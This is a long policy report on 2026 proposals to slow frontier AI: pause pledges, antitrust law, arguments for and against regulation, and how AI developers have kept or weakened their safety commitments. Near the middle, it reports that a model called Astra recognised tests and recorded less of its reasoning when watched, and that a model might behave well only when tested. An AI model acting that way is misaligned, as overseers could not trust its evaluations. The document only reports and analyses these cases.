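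The pledge would take effect once every listed lab had N signatories, so checking the condition requires only an honest count by whoever runs the website. The site would confirm where each person worked, keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, and publish a running total for each lab without naming the lab. The condition is very demanding because the proposal lists seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 50 and six labs had 300 signatories each, nobody would have to stop if the seventh had only 12.

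Nobody had launched the pledge when the proposal appeared. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. The organisers would also have to confirm where signatories work without alerting their employers, and the proposal has no real solution for this. A walkout may matter less over time because AI systems are doing more of the research. Even so, a public count of willing researchers would be informative, because signing would commit them to a real sacrifice rather than just record their opinion.

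Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is the closest thing to a conditional commitment by a whole company. It called for a global mechanism for developers to slow AI together. The condition is that other developers take part, and someone would have to judge whether they were doing so. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* a month later thought the tools for this didn't yet exist. By the end of November, the leading developers still hadn't agreed on terms for a joint slowdown. Anthropic delayed its next training run that month, but it decided to do so on its own, so the delay isn't an example of the condition being met.

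### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published the most ambitious proposal yet from the head of a leading developer. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

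They argue that solving alignment might not be enough, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, alongside other tests, as the measure for a limit on capability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and records the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token. The perplexity is then exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely options. A better model that gives each one a probability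 of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Since lower scores are better, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun to publish its own scores, although they are commercially sensitive. But if thezvi is right that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it, so a limit would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

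Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model does. They don't say where to set it, as Constantin points out, and they leave enforcement open. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Until someone fills these gaps, OpenAI has no defined limit to break, and its rivals can accept one only in principle.

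### The antitrust problem

Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A court might treat an agreement between AI developers to delay better models like an agreement between carmakers to delay better engines, since both would make customers wait. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence if they find that such an agreement harms competition.

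Antitrust cases like these depend on showing an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own is on much safer legal ground than two that agree to slow down. This makes conditional commitments legally risky. If one company publicly offers to slow down provided its rival does, and the rival then slows down, a plaintiff could argue that the two have made a deal. OpenAI's charter could raise a similar question, since it promises to stop competing with another developer.

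Anthropic's Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, said that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety. A few days later, Chris Lehane, the company's head of policy, said that the top labs had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026).

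By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including those by Amodei and Altman about a waiver. Four executives can endorse the same essay without making an agreement, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies did more than express similar opinions. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the discussions that a joint slowdown requires.

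Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they aren't antitrust experts, suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Developers could make separate commitments without discussing them, keep commercially sensitive information to themselves, and consult the competition authorities in advance. They should also avoid agreeing on prices or output, or punishing companies that don't take part. But if a developer can't discuss its plans with rivals, it has less reason to be confident that they will stop when it does, and that confidence was the main attraction of acting together. A mutual auditor could provide some of it by passing on test results and checking each company's compliance separately.

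Governments could also exempt companies from antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett point to section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under the act. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies would need the administration's help to use it, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to any such waiver. He argues that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology, and that a few powerful labs in one country would decide how fast it advances. His objection is strongest against a waiver that lets the labs choose the limits in private. A narrower waiver could cover only pauses that an independent auditor triggers, with published tests and an end date. Legislators could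 avoid the need for a waiver by imposing the same limits on every developer, since a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors.

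## Two cases against relying on developers' restraint

Some people think the dangers of advanced AI are too great to leave to companies' judgement, and want governments to make restraint compulsory. Others oppose any slowdown, whether voluntary or compulsory. They fear it would help China or the least careful developers, make later progress more dangerous, or protect today's leading companies from competition.

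### Amodei's case for a law

Although Amodei defends Anthropic's voluntary measures, he doesn't think such measures are enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence but argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. In the example of the four developers, even if three cut their risk to zero, the fourth would still have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

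Amodei came to support binding rules fairly recently. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests but did little to restrict what they could build. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that nobody knew earlier what form the dangers would take, so stricter rules might have missed them. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped convince him that the risks had arrived. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block an unsafe one, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a plane.

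In November he proposed five principles for American legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in full:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test the models. The government may block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
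3. Companies must accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, and an agency may extend it.
5. The authorities may block the training or use of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle would turn a threshold commitment into law. A company could no longer decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, or rewrite the threshold when it became inconvenient.

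Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of lawsuits deters it too little.

Government testing can also fail. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. But the FAA, the regulator Amodei uses as a model, had certified the plane. A regulator that relies on a company for information can miss what the company leaves out, which is a good reason to combine the second principle with the third.

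Congress has passed little AI legislation so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Some in Congress want to go much further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

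### Why the AI Futures Project wants a longer slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Amodei the day after his November essay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the first three principles and likes the proposed waiting period, though he would make it longer. He disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety research needs and what the government should limit.

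Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says little about international cooperation in his essay. Lifland thinks that making them very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI systems speed up their work. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so the United States would use up its lead before the research was finished. Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an international deal.

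He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Under the group's plan, a successful deal would have both countries pause frontier development for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares this to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

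The disagreement about what to limit concerns Amodei's fifth principle, which requires officials to judge whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities. Lifland thinks people will inevitably contest these judgements because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap by counting chips and monitoring their use, without having to agree on whether a particular model is safe. But a cap slows careful and careless developers equally, and it becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same computing power.

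OpenAI's release of its Astra model illustrates the problem with safety findings. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator might have been more cautious, but it would have had the same inconclusive evidence. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest against their own.

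### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, have drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They argue that societies take strict precautions against far smaller dangers, for example in the nuclear industry. They don't think licensing would solve the problem, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either.

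They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. The agreement therefore eventually has to cover the whole world, though China and the United States would lead it.

The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

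Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at half speed all 16 would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They could reach 10²² in about two weeks, so someone with a small cluster could still break the lower limit in secret.

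Better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within these limits, so the agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues believe this could work because advanced chips are expensive, come from a few suppliers, and are needed in the thousands for frontier training.

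They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt companies and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. If they are right about the risk of extinction, the agreement is worth these drawbacks. Someone who shares Amodei's belief that developers can make the risk very small would have much less reason to accept them.

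### Losing ground to rivals

President Trump objects to a slowdown because, as Alberto quotes him, "whoever wins AI wins". He has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter regulation. The same argument applies to competition between companies. If the most careful developers slow down, the least careful ones may end up with the most powerful models.

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigners who tell companies, their employees and even whole countries to stop regardless of what others do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander considers a global pause the best outcome but an unlikely one. If it doesn't happen, he argues, people's survival may depend on leading companies that take alignment seriously, and campaigns for unilateral stopping could drive the people who care most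 about alignment out of those companies.

Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks that resigning and warning the public obviously works. Events in September 2026 give him some support. AI leaders called for a slowdown soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. But the attack on Hugging Face had also become public by then, so it's hard to know how much the resignation mattered.

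Amodei has two main replies about China. He thinks America's lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he would protect it by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. He also thinks limiting self-improving AI would do little strategic harm, because it would merely slow progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

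However, the export controls could make a deal with China harder. China has voiced concern that American AI leaders are coordinating a slowdown to stop it from catching up (Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026)). Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Controls might protect an American lead of several months but reduce the chance of an agreement that could last for years. This matters more to Lifland, who thinks those years are necessary, than to Amodei.

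The lost-lead argument applies only to a partial pause, because no developer catches up when all of them stop. It is also weaker against a pause shorter than the leader's lead.

Observer suggests avoiding the problem by slowing only the release of models, much as drug companies test new drugs before selling them but keep developing others. This would preserve a developer's lead in research. But delaying only the release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

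### What accumulates during a pause

Karnofsky and other supporters of conditional pauses worry that capabilities could jump when a pause ends, a problem known as overhang. If governments banned larger training runs for several years but let chipmakers and researchers continue their work, chips would become cheaper, companies would buy more of them, and researchers would find better training methods. When the ban ended, developers could use all of this at once. Capabilities would then rise in one large and much more dangerous step, instead of through a series of modest improvements that would each have given people time to find and correct mistakes.

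The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument against a pause in 2023. She pointed out that computing performance per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/2.5) during a pause of *t* years, or 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. The increase would be about 74% after two years and only 3% after six weeks. Cheaper chips are therefore a minor problem for the short pauses companies have tried so far, though the formula doesn't account for any additional chips they buy or better methods they discover.

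Those methods can matter even in a short pause. Anthropic continued small-scale internal research while it delayed its next training run, according to Mynavi News. What its researchers learned in the meantime can improve the model it trains in January, so the delay may set the company back by less than six weeks.

The overhang argument applies only if a pause is temporary and leaves out some of the work that drives AI forward. Whether the pause ends suddenly also matters. Governments could raise the limits gradually, but Belrose expected politicians to do this hastily or badly. A cap on computing power for research would slow the development of ideas as well as training. MIRI's agreement would also restrict research, but it would track new chips rather than stop their production, so if it collapsed after ten years, developers might have far more computing power than when it began.

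The best reply is that a jump in capabilities need not be disastrous if safety research has advanced even further. It is hard to predict whether safety research would advance that far, and Belrose thought a pause would also make that research worse.

### Belrose's wider case against a pause

Belrose argued that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try an idea on a model, see what goes wrong, fix it and test the idea on a more capable model. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, achieved very little.

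Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could stay busy for a year or two without better ones. Belrose's argument is stronger against a pause lasting decades, because researchers might eventually learn most of what they can from existing models. It therefore counts more against MIRI's proposal than against Amodei's.

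She was also optimistic about alignment itself. Developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She thought training would probably remove a secret plan to harm people, because training adjusts everything that contributes to a model's behaviour. But Scher and colleagues stress that developers don't understand most of what those numbers do. Training also reinforces the behaviour that developers reward. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, as Astra might have, its good scores give developers little reason to correct it.

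Many of Belrose's other objections concern pauses that cover only some countries. She predicted that the least cautious researchers would move abroad, that illegal labs would rent computers overseas, and that governments outside the pause would invest more to get ahead. A global agreement would avoid most of this. But she also opposed a global pause, because she feared that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent worldwide tyranny.

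Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more, since whoever controls advanced AI could use it for surveillance and repression. Both dangers are speculative. A narrowly written treaty that lets inspectors examine only chips and AI research would at least be less dangerous than a general world authority.

### Who benefits from the rules

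Others also support Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and think leading developers use talk of safety to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating labs with large legal teams would let them write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

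Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points to the billions of dollars people made from Anthropic's stock market listing. It also alleges that many organisations likely to audit AI companies have financial or personal ties to Anthropic's circle. Such ties would be a conflict of interest, but they wouldn't show that auditing is a bad idea. A law could require evaluators to disclose their funding and prevent companies from choosing their own evaluators.

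Anthropic responds to the charge about competitors by saying that it supports exemptions for smaller companies. The main state laws it has backed apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that these exemptions spare them extra compliance work. The principles Amodei proposed in November would probably slow Anthropic and OpenAI more than a small rival, since only companies at or near the frontier would have to follow them. They could still be a serious obstacle for a rival once it got close to the frontier.

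Some people who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warned that AI companies might support a weak federal law that also stopped states from passing stronger ones. Its example was Washington state's facial recognition law. Microsoft supported the law, which prescribed optional audits, while many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. Amodei argued in 2026 that federal law should instead set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, but Congress could still pass a weak law that blocks stronger state ones.

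A company's self-interest is a good reason not to let it write the rules, even though the rules it proposes may be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving him so much power over the response. This objection applies regardless of how long a pause lasts or how many countries join it. It applies to voluntary restraint at least as much as to law, because a company acting alone chooses both the rules and the people who check them.

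### The facts in dispute

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan propose preparing now for a slowdown, through policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. This is a sensible compromise for people who aren't sure which side is right, but it only postpones the choice, which depends largely on four factual questions.

If developers nearly always keep their promises, a law adds less protection and its drawbacks are harder to justify. But if Amodei is right that one defector can endanger everyone, a good average isn't enough, because the least reliable frontier developer matters most.

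Rodriguez argues that rivals benefit from every week a company delays. If developers give up their precautions under this competitive pressure, supporters of regulation will conclude that governments must restrain all developers. Opponents of a slowdown will conclude that only careful companies will ever slow down, and that careless ones will benefit.

Amodei hopes a pause would provide an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. A pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. The AI Futures Project estimates, using its model, that Anthropic's six-week delay postponed them by only a few days.

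MIRI's agreement would fail if countries could hide large numbers of chips, and a company's promise is worth less if outsiders can't check whether the company has kept it. Reliable checks would also weaken the argument about China, because the United States would no longer have to take China's word that it had stopped.

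## Do AI developers keep their safety promises?

AI developers have kept some of the many safety promises they have made since 2023 and partly kept many others. Their record is worst on the promises that matter most for a pause. By June 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to stop work if their models became too dangerous.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House set no penalties and no procedure for checking whether the companies complied.

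Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The four authors are academics who argue that companies should have to disclose how they meet their public commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

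One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, which deals with misuse of its products. The commitment doesn't define "empowers", so Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Anthropic didn't, because it had described safety work as a goal for the whole company but published nothing about this team's powers.

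Two of the authors scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. They would have agreed on about half by tossing coins, so the wording left a lot of room for interpretation. All four authors settled the disagreements together.

The average company scored 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

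| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the US government |
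| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every risk that the commitment names |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

One of the paper's tables lists the last average as 23% and gives Palantir full marks for the security of its model weights, but the text includes Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero.

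The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The figures support this, since six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer. Forum members also got points for sharing information through the forum, which widened the gap a little.

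The method's biggest weakness is that it can't detect what companies do in private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company might guard its weights very well and keep quiet about it so that thieves learn nothing. The 17% therefore measures how much companies disclosed about security, and their actual security could be much better.

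The scoring could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't show whether the promises caused the behaviour. Every company reported what its models can do, but companies also do this to advertise their models, so they would probably have done it anyway. To measure the promises' effect, researchers would have to compare companies' practices before and after signing, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed.

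An earlier check found the same pattern. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies had technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but not jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so vague that these programmes arguably complied with it.

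Transformer also cited a whistleblower's claim, first published in the *Washington Post*, that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for testing. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company's documents can show which risks it tested for but not whether it took enough time or would have delayed the launch after a bad result.

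### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that by 10 February 2025 they would publish policies, including threshold commitments, on the most serious risks from their models. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns against corner-cutting by AI companies, found that ten of the 16 hadn't publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

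This was a strict test, since a company that missed one part counted among the ten. Meta was one of them, though it published a policy in 2025. But the Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague in every policy it examined, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

Several companies published their safety policies late. xAI released a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies during 2025. Others still hadn't done what they promised nearly 16 months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026, the index noted that Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai,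 had no published policy, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The companies had also promised to follow their policies. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes several cases where she thinks they didn't. xAI's is the clearest because its policy set a numerical limit. The company said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49%.

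OpenAI and critics disagreed about what its safety policy required when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI had classified as highly capable at hacking, and Gallagher reads the policy as requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

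The evidence against Google is weaker. That same month it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy called for new safety evaluations after a material improvement. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, and later said additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. If so, it may have kept its promise, but users could not verify this.

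In each of these cases, the company interpreted its own promise when it already had a model to release. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has published safety grades for AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts included Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

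According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the experts share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its questionnaire. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. Each expert decided how much each indicator counted. The grades are therefore best read as the opinions of a knowledgeable but worried group.

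The index's main finding about promises is easier to check because it concerns published policies. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. All four had also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

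### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and has changed its promises repeatedly since:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The interval between rounds of tests grows from three months to six, and the exception covers any rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
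| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause and adds regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |

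The most important promise that Anthropic kept under the old policy concerned chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping someone build such a weapon. It activated the stricter safeguards that the policy required, even though it had no firm evidence that its models had passed the threshold. These safeguards included classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and limits on how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems.

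This case also provides some evidence of cause and effect, which the White House study lacks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The work required help from busy teams across the company, and the classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate customers. The policy gave everyone a common goal and put one official in charge of coordinating the work. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't neutral, but he admits that he doesn't know whether this goal deserved so much effort.

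However, Anthropic had made the promise easier to keep. In the same month that it activated the safeguards, it changed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees would be able to steal the weights and that they didn't significantly affect the risk. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had expected the standard to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available.

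Anthropic has kept smaller promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April it had met two of its new safety goals, one of which was to launch research projects on ambitious forms of security. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also discloses lapses from the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

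### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change by the worry that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest safeguards will set the pace and Anthropic will lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Gallagher notes that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

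Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this evidence was too weak to persuade them.

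Some of the safeguards for later levels might also have been impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. The company would then have had to pause, perhaps for years, or change its policy.

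Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff come under great pressure to conclude that the model isn't dangerous. According to Gallagher, he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His argument is a serious objection to threshold commitments in which the developer interprets its own tests, but it could equally support having someone else interpret them.

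Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, acknowledging that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. The new policy still requires delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't matched them. "Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. The first requirement lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the company judges for itself whether either situation has arisen.

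### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the policy had long allowed for rivals who didn't follow similar rules. He never thought its purpose was to produce a voluntary pause. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

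Some critics think Anthropic actually promised to be bound by its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

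Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, take a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They note that the exception for careless rivals was in a footnote, and that Anthropic didn't correct people who thought the promise was binding. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to think that an honest change is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

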